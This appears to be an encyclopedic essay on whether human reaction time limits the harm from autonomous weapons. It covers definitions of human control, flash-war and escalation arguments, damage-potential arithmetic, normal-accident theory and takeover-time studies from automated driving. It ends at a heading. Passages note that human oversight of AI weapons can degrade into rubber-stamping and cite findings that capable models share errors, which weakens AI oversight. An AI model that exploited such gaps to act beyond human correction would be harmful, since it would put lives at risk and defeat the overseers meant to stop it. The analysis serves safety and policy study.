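# Human reaction time as a safety margin against autonomous weapons

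## The argument that faster weapons make war less stable

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Speed is one of the main reasons for building one. Software can pick out an incoming missile, choose an interceptor and fire it while a trained crew is still reading the screen. Several scholars of international security argue that this speed is dangerous because slow human reactions have worked as a safety margin, leaving time to notice a machine's error before it kills the wrong people or sets off a war that neither side wanted.

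The argument is mostly about how fast decisions are made. Autonomy shortens the time between seeing something and shooting at it, but does little to change how fast missiles fly. Ballistic missiles could cross continents in half an hour long before anyone thought of letting software choose targets.

### Who decides, and when

The definition above is close to the Pentagon's in Directive 3000.09, a policy document issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the newer wording, which includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they can attack without waiting for the operator. The American categories depend on what the operator does rather than on how sophisticated the machine is (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so a simple device can count as an autonomous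 weapon while a very sophisticated one does not. States have not agreed on an international definition.

Paul Scharre, who helped to draft the Pentagon's policy and later moved to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave diplomats in Geneva a way to sort weapons by the operator's role, in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015):

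- **In the loop:** a person must approve each attack, and the machine stops and waits until that happens. The crew of a Reaper, the American remotely piloted drone, decides on every missile it fires. A weapon under this kind of control is not an autonomous weapon.
- **On the loop:** a person watches and can stop the weapon, but the weapon does not wait. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry against missiles in the last seconds of their approach, works this way in its automatic mode.
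- **Out of the loop:** no person can intervene while the weapon operates. The usual example is Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area, searches for the signals of enemy radars and dives on one it finds. Its crew picks the area and the type of target, and nobody approves the particular radar.

The same weapon can move between these categories. Patriot, the American air-defence missile system, has a mode in which an operator orders each launch, but its crew can also switch it to an automatic mode in which it fires unless the operator stops it.

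In 2015, Scharre counted at least 30 nations with defences that had a supervised automatic mode for attacks too fast or too numerous for human operators. He called these defences a limited type of autonomous weapon, and stressed that their operators were close enough to disable them by hand if the software ignored a command. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) prefer to call such defences automatic, because they repeat pre-programmed actions in a fairly controlled setting and fire at objects, not people. They reserve "autonomous" for machines that roam open and changing surroundings for long periods without supervision. By that definition, no military had an autonomous weapon in 2017, though they admit there is a large grey area.

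The choice of definition matters because much of the available experience of people supervising very fast weapons comes from these defensive systems. That experience is direct evidence about autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition, but evidence about their precursors under Altmann and Sauer's, and it comes from a simpler setting than the one Altmann and Sauer worry about.

The definitions may also change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update because people still disagree about what the term covers. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that software that merges sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. This matters for the argument about speed because such software can make a war move faster even when a person approves every strike. In June 2026 the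 White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text.

### Why speed looks like strength

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot turned strategist, greatly influenced military thinking about tempo. He described combat as a cycle that each side repeats. A pilot observes the situation, orients himself (works out what it means, given what he already knows and expects), decides what to do, and acts, which changes the situation and restarts the cycle. A side that completes the cycle faster keeps changing the situation while its opponent is still reacting to the previous one, so even the opponent's sensible choices come too late.

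Soldiers call this getting inside the opponent's decision loop, and Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses it to explain much of the military interest in AI. Software can speed up observation and some of the orientation. An autonomous weapon also takes over the decision to attack a particular target, which removes both the person, who is the slowest component, and the radio link. Altmann and Sauer, who want these weapons banned, concede that not having to wait for a link gives them a clear tactical advantage over remotely controlled ones.

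Enthusiasts for tempo can overlook that the orientation step in Boyd's cycle can be wrong. A force that misreads what it sees and then moves through the cycle very quickly will do the wrong thing sooner and more often. Most of the argument for human slowness starts from this problem.

Two terms used in 2017 describe where the race for faster combat might end. John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, used "hyperwar" for combat in which people play almost no part in the observe-orient-decide-act cycle. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, introduced English-speaking readers to "battlefield singularity", a term from Chinese military writing for the point at which combat moves too fast for the human mind and commanders must leave most decisions to machines. Both terms describe predicted conditions, and Allen and Husain wrote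 largely to urge the United States to prepare.

American planners now make a similar point. Targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 accepts that the speed of future war, together with rivals' progress in AI, may require "completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The same document warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas, and a Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that at the end of September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and complained that war was moving faster than the process behind it. By 2 December, an internal Pentagon memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing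 the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### The case for slowness

Scharre had already made the core of the opposing argument in his 2015 talk. He reminded the diplomats of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another drove American stock prices down by nearly a tenth within minutes, too fast for people to step in. He said autonomous weapons that met in a crisis might interact in a similar way and cause what he called a flash war. He claimed only that such interactions "could lead to unanticipated outcomes" and that governments ought to discuss rules of the road.

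Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, examined a different problem, catastrophic accidents with weapons that choose their own targets. The danger depends on how much harm a faulty weapon could do before a person can correct it, which he calls its damage potential. This argument does not require an enemy algorithm. His 2018 book, *Army of None*, also treats these subjects separately, with one chapter on the risk of the weapons failing, another on an arms race in speed, and a third on stability.

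In their short essay *Speed Kills*, Altmann and Sauer (2016) imagined two rival swarms of armed drones close together during a severe crisis. Either swarm could destroy the other within the flight time of a missile, which at that range means seconds, so the software on each side would have to shoot quickly or risk losing its weapons. A misread glint of sunlight could be enough to start the shooting. They granted that humans err and that machines are faster, but concluded that "slow is good" when things threaten to get out of hand.

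Altmann and Sauer's 2017 article supports this argument with examples from the Cold War, when both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack. In their account, human reasoning led to restraint each time, partly because officers had time to check the alarm again. Bombers needed hours to arrive and ballistic missiles 10 to 30 minutes. An autonomous weapon that must react in a split second leaves no time for such checks. The article ends with a call for a legally binding ban.

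All the nuclear false alarms on record ended well, but if one had led to a launch, perhaps nobody would be compiling the list. The record therefore cannot be used to estimate how reliably people catch such errors, though it does show that they sometimes have when they had minutes to do so.

In his 2019 article "When Speed Kills", the American political scientist Michael Horowitz considers separately how faster operations and reduced human control affect arms races and deterrence, according to GovAI's summary, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. Other writers tend to blend the two properties, but a weapon can have one without much of the other. In remarks that appear in NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz also observed that fighting at machine speed may lead a country to lose sooner as well as to win sooner.

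He worries most about the prospect of a quick defeat in a conventional war between nuclear powers. His 2026 article argues that leaders who expect conventional fighting to move very fast may fear losing before they have had time to think about their nuclear weapons. They may then adopt riskier arrangements in advance, such as launching on warning of an attack or giving subordinates authority to fire. The fear of a fast war does this harm even if no machine malfunctions and the war never comes.

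Horowitz also gives the best reasons to doubt this argument. He points out that many of the pessimistic arguments assume militaries will behave foolishly, when militaries want weapons that work and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. The abstract of *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warns that fighting at machine speed could raise the risk of unintended escalation, but also suggests that well-used autonomous systems could give decision-makers more time in a crisis. For example, a program that recognises a missile launch a minute sooner gives a president another minute to decide. In 2026 Horowitz judged that the evidence does not support even a weak empirical claim about how better algorithms will affect nuclear stability. He expects the effect to depend heavily on how confident states are that they could still retaliate after a first strike.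 *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, likewise treats forecasts about these weapons in crises as educated guesses, though worth making before the technology matures.

### Three claims that people run together

"Speed is dangerous" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

Speed makes accidents worse because a faulty weapon can attack more times before anyone stops it. This can happen with a single weapon and a single fault, in peacetime or in war, even if the opponent uses no automation. A military could reduce this danger on its own by building a pause into the weapon.

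*Speed makes crises harder to stop.* This danger arises between two or more sides, and every weapon might be working as its designers intended. One worry is that one side's software will set off the other's. Another is crisis instability, in which leaders on each side see a gain in striking first or fear waiting. A human pause on one side alone might not help, and could tempt the other to exploit it. Altmann and Sauer limit the escalation claim to opponents who both have autonomous weapons. They also argue that such weapons would encourage surprise attacks because they mean fewer casualties for the attacker, are low in cost, and can attack in swarms that are hard to defend against. These reasons have little to do with reaction time, so a longer human pause would not remove them.

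Speed drives an arms race in laboratories and budgets, possibly years before anyone fires a shot. Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, acknowledged this pressure in 2016. Altmann and Sauer quote him ruling out machines with lethal authority, except for things faster than human reaction such as cyber warfare, but conceding that a rival more willing to delegate might force the US to reconsider. Their own arms-race argument depends just as much on cheap components and easily copied software, which slow autonomous weapons would share.

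An air-defence crew's fatal mistake is evidence for the accident claim, but it provides almost no evidence about whether two navies would blunder into war. Similarly, a surge in drone spending does not show that drones are hard to stop once they start shooting. The idea of human reaction time as a safety margin applies mainly to accidents and crises. It relates to the arms race only indirectly, because competition may push governments to give up that margin.

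### The human time margin

Whether a person can prevent a particular harm depends on two quantities. *Needed time* is how long a person takes to notice a machine's error, understand it, decide, and make the correction take effect. *Available time* is how long passes between the first visible sign of the error and harm that cannot be undone. The difference between them is the human time margin:

human time margin = available time − needed time

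Suppose a ship's gun in automatic mode labels a friendly helicopter as a missile. The wrong label appears on the operator's screen six seconds before the shells hit. The operator needs nine seconds to stop the gun: two to notice the label, four to realise that it is wrong, one to decide and two to halt the gun. With these invented figures, she is three seconds too late to save the helicopter, however conscientious she is. If the gun waited an extra ten seconds after labelling a target before it fired, she would have seven seconds to spare.

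Whether an operator has enough time to correct a weapon's error depends on the kind of control. With the human out of the loop, no correction can take effect, however slow the weapon is. A weapon with a human in the loop waits for approval, so the operator can extend the available time by withholding it. Waiting also causes harm if the target turns out to be a real missile, but the formula includes only harm from the machine's error.

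A positive margin makes a rescue possible but does not guarantee one. The operator on the ship may spend her extra ten seconds on another screen, or trust the label because the last two hundred were right. Time pressure also changes how people think. Horowitz, drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, notes that it pushes them towards quick intuitive judgement and away from the deliberate kind that checking requires. The idea that extra time improves safety is therefore a testable hypothesis, which predicts that people who get more time will catch more of the machine's errors. If they mostly use the time to agree with the machine, a slower weapon delays the harm without preventing it.

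## How delay turns a fault into damage

The gun in the last example had only one helicopter to shoot down. Where there are more targets, a weapon with plenty of ammunition can repeat its mistake, and often will, because software that misidentifies one object tends to misidentify similar ones in the same way. The harm then depends on how many targets the weapon attacks before somebody stops it.

Scharre's 2016 analysis centres on how delay turns a fault into damage. He divides the risk of a weapon into the probability that it stops behaving as its operators intend and the consequences if it does. Testing and better software lower the probability, while human intervention mostly limits the consequences, which he measures by damage potential.

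### What damage potential depends on

Scharre begins with a weapon's inherent hazard, or how bad the results could be if it performed its task incorrectly. The hazard depends on the weapon's armament, targets and surroundings. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a weapon that attacks people endangers civilians more than one that attacks only radars.

How often and over how wide an area that hazard can cause harm depends on the time from failure to correction, the speed of the attacks, the amount of ammunition on board and the weapon's geographic reach. Scharre contrasts an intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs with a small quadcopter carrying a pistol. Both might be fully autonomous, but the bomber could do far more damage before anyone regained control.

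The correction time starts when the weapon begins to fail, which may be well before anything looks wrong. It is therefore any period in which the fault is invisible plus the needed time defined earlier.

A means of intervening is worth little if a person cannot use it in time. An inattentive driver in a self-driving car moving through dense traffic at highway speed has a steering wheel and a brake, but only what Scharre calls "the illusion of control". An attentive driver in a slow car could use the same brake to prevent a long series of collisions, even if they braked too late to prevent the first.

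### Four ways to attack a radar

To show how the factors combine, Scharre imagines four weapons with the same radar-seeking sensor and software. He supposes that the software starts to misidentify friendly or civilian objects as enemy radars.

- **HARM**, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. It can hit the wrong thing only if that thing lies within its limited field of view during that short time. If it does, the crew can stop firing more of them.
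- **Harpy**, the circling munition described earlier, stays up for more than two and a half hours and searches a wide area, so it is more likely to come across a wrong target. It can still destroy only one. The crew can stop launching, but may be unable to recall the Harpys already in the air.
- **A drone that asks for approval** (hypothetical) would search as widely as Harpy, but radio each target to a person and wait. One missile might go astray, after which the person could refuse the rest.
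- **A drone that does not ask** (hypothetical) could stay up for 8 to 24 hours, roam thousands of miles and attack wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

Scharre judges that the drone needing human approval to fire has about the same limited potential for damage as HARM, despite its much longer search. The other drone could do far more damage because it carries several missiles and fires them without human approval. It is also reusable, so a government might send it to patrol during a crisis before deciding to fight, whereas launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force.

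The comparison is a thought experiment, and it assumes that the person notices the first error. It also shows that giving a person time to react is only one way to limit harm. A missile that goes wrong, for example, does so only once. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, the Australian legal researcher Tim McFarland warns of "runaway failure" if nobody can intervene, but notes that armed forces already tolerate missiles that nobody can steer in flight and mines that lie unsupervised for long periods.

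### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Forty identical armed drones patrol a front. A software fault makes them classify friendly trucks as enemy ones. Each drone attacks once every 4 seconds and has ammunition for 20 attacks. The operators need 20 seconds from the start of the fault to stop the drones.

wrong attacks per weapon = the smaller of (ammunition carried) and (attack rate × correction time)

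In 20 seconds each drone makes 5 wrong attacks, well short of its 20 rounds, and the forty drones together make 200.

The human time margin leads to the same result if the fault is visible at once. The first truck's margin is minus 16 seconds, because the drone hits it after 4 seconds and the operators need 20. The sixth truck would have come under attack after 24 seconds, so its margin is plus 4 seconds and it survives. Damage potential is the number of targets that the correction comes too late to save.

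Changing the attack rate and the correction time gives these results:

| One attack every | Correction time | Wrong attacks per drone | Across 40 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 12 s | 3 | 120 |
| 4 s | 20 s | 5 | 200 |
| 4 s | 40 s | 10 | 400 |
| 2 s | 20 s | 10 | 400 |
| 0.4 s | 20 s | 20 (out of ammunition) | 800 |
| 0.4 s | 10 s | 20 (out of ammunition) | 800 |
| 0.4 s | 2 s | 5 | 200 |

Doubling the attack rate increases the damage exactly as much as doubling the correction time, but engineers can change the weapon much more than they can change the operator. If a new drone attacks ten times as fast, the operators must stop it in 2 seconds instead of 20 to keep the damage at 200, and nobody expects training to make people ten times faster.

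A drone that attacks every 0.4 seconds runs out of ammunition after 8 seconds, so an army that cut its correction time from 20 seconds to 10 would save no trucks. Carrying less ammunition would help immediately. Forty Harpys, which nobody supervises, could make at most 40 wrong attacks, compared with 200 by the supervised drones in the example.

### Faults that every copy shares

A flaw in a program is normally present in every copy of it, so Scharre says militaries must consider the combined damage potential of all the weapons of one type in operation at the same time. People make mistakes too, but he thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make the same mistake in the same way. He cites eight American F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down as the planes crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not revealed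 the problem.

A fault that strikes every drone at once causes the same average harm as independent faults, but concentrates it. Suppose each drone in the example has a 1 in 100 chance of developing the fault on any given day. If the drones fail independently, they will make an average of 2 wrong attacks a day (40 × 1/100 × 5), and many will almost never fail together. If all forty always fail together, the average is still 2, but they will make 200 wrong attacks on about one day in 100 and none on the others. An army can absorb an average of 2 wrong attacks a day more easily than 200 in 20 seconds.

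Mass failures may also take longer to stop. The figure of 200 applies if one command halts every drone. If a single operator has to halt them one by one, the first after 20 seconds and another every 2 seconds after that, the total rises to 560 and the last ten drones use up all their ammunition.

Research on civilian AI suggests that buying targeting software from several suppliers may be a weaker remedy than one would hope. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found that different models often err together, particularly when they share algorithms, training data or an underlying foundation model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after accounting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. *Why Better Models Can Create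 Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated financial markets and found that the failures of two highly capable models from different companies were more strongly correlated than those of two weak models from the same company.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because an outcome that surprises everyone pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. None of these results comes from targeting software, so militaries would have to measure shared errors in that software themselves.

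### What a person in the loop can limit

If every drone had to wait for approval, an operator who wrongly approved the first attack could still refuse the second. In the example, even if every operator missed the first error, there would be one wrong attack per drone, or 40 instead of 200. Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker in a financial market, because each attack needs its own decision and one failure does not automatically lead to many. He cites the American Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 but regained control before the error could multiply.

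Human approval limits the damage only if the operators find out that the first attack was wrong before they approve the next. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a recognition system that mistakenly flags someone as armed. A person checks the video, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. If the same system is in an autonomous weapon that has flown beyond radio range, there may be nobody who can stop the attack. The person in the example catches the mistake because the video is separate evidence. An operator who sees only a symbol marked "hostile" has nothing to compare it with.

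C-RAM, which defends American bases against rockets and mortar shells, comes closer to the ideal. Its software marks no-fire zones around friendly aircraft more precisely than a person could. An operator then verifies each target before the gun fires and might notice something the programmers never considered, so the two checks are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

Approval can also become a formality. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that oversight breaks down when people are moving too fast, cannot see the underlying data, or work in an institution that rewards speed over verification. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly warns that supervision by people on the loop turns into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. In the example, operators who approved everything would allow all 800 wrong attacks, four times as many as the drones would make if they did not wait for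 approval and supervisors stopped them after 20 seconds. Approving twenty targets at once has the same weakness, because the operator has no chance to learn from the first before approving the rest.

### Normal accidents

Even an alert operator with good information may not understand a fault in time. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory about this after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. *Accidents, Normal*, his short summary of the theory, describes systems with two properties. In a *complex* system, small failures can combine in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, each step leads straight to the next, the steps cannot be delayed or reordered, and there is little slack. A few minor failures can wreck a system with both properties before anyone works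 out what is happening. Perrow calls such accidents normal because the system makes them inevitable, though they may be very rare.

Complexity and tight coupling both reduce the human time margin. Complexity makes a fault harder to understand, so people need more time, and tight coupling reduces the time they have.

According to Scharre, the first failures at Three Mile Island, the automatic safety responses and the operators' first actions all happened within 13 seconds. None of those actions dealt with the real causes. The operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to find that another valve had stuck open. Perrow credits the insight that saved the rest of the reactor core to a newcomer who arrived about two hours into the accident. The operators needed both more time and someone with a fresh view of the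 problem.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, considers it likely in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) that autonomous weapons will be both highly complex and very tightly coupled. Scharre's remedy is to create slack by putting a person between one attack and the next. UNIDIR is less confident that this will work, because it treats the person as a backup component, and backups can cause accidents by making a system harder to understand and its users less careful. Surprises are most likely when a machine acts without immediate instructions, its users do not know how it behaves in different situations, and it gives them little feedback. A weapon on a distant mission could easily meet all three conditions.

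Perrow concluded that society should abandon, scale back or completely redesign the most dangerous of these systems. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) find him too pessimistic. They agree that backups often add complexity, but point out that engineers can also simplify a system and loosen its coupling. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake before it endangers anyone. They add that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink the ship.

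A pause between attacks, like the space between aircraft, can limit the damage from a fault that nobody predicted, provided that the operator recognises it as a fault. Pauses are harder to keep in war because an enemy will try to exploit them. UNIDIR notes that a commander may also prefer radio silence to being able to monitor a weapon and shut it down.

Perrow's theory predicts accidents, but he thinks catastrophes are hard to produce. Hundreds of chemical plants could have had a disaster like the one that killed thousands of people at Bhopal, India, but no other plant has. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years with similar potential, but none met the other conditions for a catastrophe, such as the right wind and people nearby. Damage potential is likewise an upper limit, because the forty drones make 200 wrong attacks only if they find 200 friendly trucks.

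### When a faster weapon does less harm

Damage potential leaves out how often a weapon fails, so it cannot show by itself that a slower weapon is safer. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) believes autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than human soldiers ever have. If he is right, a fast weapon might fail so rarely that it does less harm overall, even though each failure does more.

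average harm per mission = probability of a fault × wrong attacks per fault

In the example, a fault causes 40 wrong attacks if the drones wait for approval and 200 if they do not. Drones that do not wait therefore cause the same average number of wrong attacks if they develop faults one-fifth as often. If the waiting drones fail on 1 mission in 100, they make an average of 0.4 wrong attacks per mission, and drones that do not wait match this if they fail on 1 mission in 500. At 1 in 1,000, they would do half as much harm as the waiting drones. Drones that attack every 0.4 seconds and use up their ammunition would have to reach 1 in 2,000 to match the waiting drones. If operators could stop the original drones sooner, in 12 seconds, 1 in 300 would be enough.

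This is a serious objection to the case for slowness, because improvements of that size are plausible. Scharre cites estimates that the software industry averages 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code and that rigorous testing has sometimes cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5, roughly a hundredfold improvement. Errors in code do not translate directly into wrong attacks. The objection is even stronger for isolated mistakes that the weapon would not repeat, because correction time makes no difference to them and the weapon with the lower error rate does less harm.

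The error rate is hard to establish. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the drones fail on fewer than 1 mission in 500, an army would need about 1,500 test missions in a row without a fault. For 1 in 2,000 it would need about 6,000. The tests would also have to resemble the war the drones will fight in, including the enemy's attempts to deceive them. ARI warns that performance outside training conditions gets worse unpredictably and without warning. Scharre recalls that after the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA staff's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Uncertainty on that scale, a factor of 1,000, would far exceed a break-even ratio of five.

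A low rate can also be misleading, because even a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly unit would produce about 200 such attacks over two million encounters.

The break-even rate also treats one disaster with 200 wrong attacks as no worse than five separate accidents with 40 each. A government that fears the single disaster more, perhaps because it could start a war, should demand a better rate than 1 in 500. But the calculation also ignores the real enemy vehicles that get through while the slower drones wait for approval. Counting that harm would strengthen the case for the faster drones.

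## How much time a person needs to catch a machine's error

The 20 seconds that the drone operators needed in the last example was an invented figure. Real timings of people overruling an autonomous weapon are scarce, and the best substitute is data from civilian cars. A partly self-driving car has to hand control back when it meets something it cannot handle, often to a person who has been reading or watching a film. Researchers have timed thousands of people taking over, mostly in simulators.

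Needed time has five parts if the delay of the communication link counts separately:

needed time = noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + link delay

Most of the figures come from two papers. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) tests how quickly people grasp a traffic scene and also reports some finer timings from earlier simulator studies. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pools the results of 129 studies.

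| Part | Best available figure | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.5 s from an alarm to looking up | Driving simulator |
| Understanding | 7 to 12 s to learn where the other cars are, 20 s or more for their speeds | Videos of traffic |
| Deciding | No separate figure | Hidden inside takeover times |
| Acting | 1.5 s from the alarm to hands on the wheel | Driving simulator |
| Link delay | None in a car, at least 0.5 s through a high-orbit satellite | Speed of light |

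The times in the rows cannot simply be added together, because a driver can reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong. The link figure is a physical minimum that excludes processing time. A satellite that stays above one spot on the equator is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a drone's picture takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach its crew, and their command takes another quarter of a second to go back. Jamming can extend that delay indefinitely.

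The half second for noticing is much too short an estimate for a weapon, because it is counted from an alarm. Software that mistakes a helicopter for a missile raises no alarm, since it has not detected an error. The operator has to spot the mistake unprompted, which might take a second or might not happen until after the helicopter has been shot down. Even a machine that does detect its own limits may warn too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests in which two real cars drifted out of their lanes. The cars warned the driver to take over only about half a second beforehand, which is as long as the simulator drivers took just to look up.

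### Seeing, understanding and predicting

Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studies how people work with machines, divides situation awareness into three levels: perception of what is present, comprehension of what it means, and projection of what will happen next. An air-defence operator reaches the first level when she sees a new symbol near the ship, the second when she understands that the symbol is a friendly helicopter with the wrong label, and the third when she foresees that the gun is about to fire at it. She can get stuck at the first level, able to list everything on the screen without realising that one of the labels is wrong.

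Lu, Coster and de Winter measured how this awareness grows with time. Their 34 participants watched animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat, with four or six other cars around them. Each person saw 24 clips lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the cars on an overhead view of the road and marked each one as slower than, faster than or as fast as their own.

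How long participants needed depended on what they were judging. They were about as good at putting cars in the right lane after 3 seconds as they ever became. Their count of the cars stopped improving measurably after 7 seconds, and their sense of the distances after 12. Their judgements of speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds, the length of the longest clips, so the experiment does not show when that improvement would have stopped. Lu and colleagues explain that people have to infer speed from changes in position, so they first need to know where the cars are.

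This order is a problem for anyone supervising a weapon, because motion often distinguishes a threat from a bystander. An operator may know where an aircraft is long before she can judge whether it is climbing away or diving towards her. ARI, which bases a proposed five-second minimum partly on this experiment, puts the point of diminishing returns at about 7 seconds. That is reasonable for counting cars but too early for judging their speeds. In the earlier example of forty drones, stopping them after 20 seconds instead of 12 meant 80 more wrong attacks.

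The real times are probably longer. The traffic was simple, with no braking or lane changes, and the participants came from an engineering university, where people tend to have good spatial skills. They were not distracted and knew a test was coming. They also did not have to work out which car mattered. The experiment therefore mostly measured perception, plus a little projection through the speed judgements, while recognising a wrong label requires comprehension.

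Studies with distracted drivers or hidden hazards give similar or slightly longer times. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared drivers who had been in control throughout with others who took control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. The second group needed at least 8 seconds to detect a possible pedestrian as reliably as the first.

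In the motorway experiment, participants who felt rushed did not do noticeably worse than those who felt they had plenty of time. With about thirty people this is weak evidence, but it suggests that feeling you have understood a scene is a poor guide to whether you have, which matters to anyone who plans to ask operators whether they had enough time.

Understanding may also take longer as sensors improve. Montgomery (2019), a naval officer, argues in *Trust in the Machine*, a US Naval War College paper, that the time for using lethal force has shrunk while the amount of relevant information has grown. She thinks American policy overestimates both the time available and the quality of human judgement, and that the armed forces should learn to trust machines more in the shortest engagements rather than slow weapons down. She relies on argument and an imagined missile attack, and offers no new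 measurements of operators.

### Acting before understanding

Drivers usually take over from an automated car much faster than they could have understood the road. In a meta-analysis of 129 studies with 4,556 participants, the mean of 520 average takeover times was 2.72 seconds, measured from the alarm or the first sign of danger until the driver first steered, braked or pressed a button. In Lu, Coster and de Winter's experiment, people who had watched the road for about that long still made large errors about where the other cars were.

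A driver can take over quickly but badly. Zhang and colleagues warn that a short takeover time may itself be a sign of danger, since some studies found that drivers with little warning braked and steered fast but violently. In one simulator study that Lu, Coster and de Winter cite, only a few drivers with a 2-second warning got through a hazard safely, while those with 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment in which some drivers braked but could then do nothing more to avoid a collision. Other simulator research suggests that drivers may take 20 to 40 seconds to regain fully steady control of the car.

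Drivers' average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending on the situation. At the slow end, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they took over after about 20 seconds. In studies that gave drivers more time, they took 1.35 seconds longer on average. Takeover time depends on both how fast drivers can respond and how fast they think they need to, so a slow takeover does not prove that the driver needed all that time.

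The same caution applies to the most striking figures on how much drivers differ. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, put 26 people in a simulator and asked them to take control when nothing was wrong. Sometimes the drivers had been watching the road and sometimes reading a newspaper. The requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds while the car travelled at 70 miles per hour. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the fastest response took 1.9 seconds and the slowest 25.7. Drivers were slower when they had been reading, and their times varied more.

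A driver who takes 25.7 seconds to put down a newspaper on an empty road would presumably move faster if a lorry were stopped ahead. But the relaxed drivers may be a better model for a weapon's operator than the ones who could see a crash coming, because an operator who does not yet know that the weapon has gone wrong has no reason to hurry either.

There is also evidence that people in real cars can be quick. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles, including one with 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers. From its data they calculated an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the meta-analysis figure. They stress that results from real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, where nearly all the other studies took place.

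### Why overruling a weapon is a different task

Some differences favour the weapon operator. Pressing a stop button takes less movement than getting into position to drive. Zhang and colleagues report an experiment in which drivers needed more time to move their arms to the wheel than to perceive and process the alarm. Holding a device such as a tablet added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover time. Military crews also train for their task, whereas most drivers in these studies were ordinary volunteers. In the motorway experiment, people who drove more often made smaller errors about distance and speed, so experience may also speed up understanding.

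The other differences mostly make the operator's task harder. A driver sees the road for herself, but an operator may see only the symbol displayed by the faulty software. The sign of trouble may also be purely visual. In the few studies that compared alarm types, drivers took 1.41 seconds longer to respond to a visual alarm than to one with sound.

Deciding is also harder for a weapons operator than for a driver, because the operator often has no safe default. A driver who brakes for a harmless shadow usually loses little, but a ship's operator who stops the gun because a target's label looks odd may let a real missile through, and she knows this before she acts. The driving experiments don't reproduce this dilemma.

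The driving figures therefore probably overstate how long an operator needs to act, and understate how long she needs to notice the error, understand it and decide. A reasonable guess is about 10 seconds for an alert operator who already knows that something is wrong and has a good view of a simple scene. She could plausibly need 20 seconds or more if she has to judge how things are moving. Nobody can give a comparable figure for noticing a fault that triggers no warning, because that depends on whether the operator is paying attention and whether she doubts the machine.

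### Watching a machine that is nearly always right

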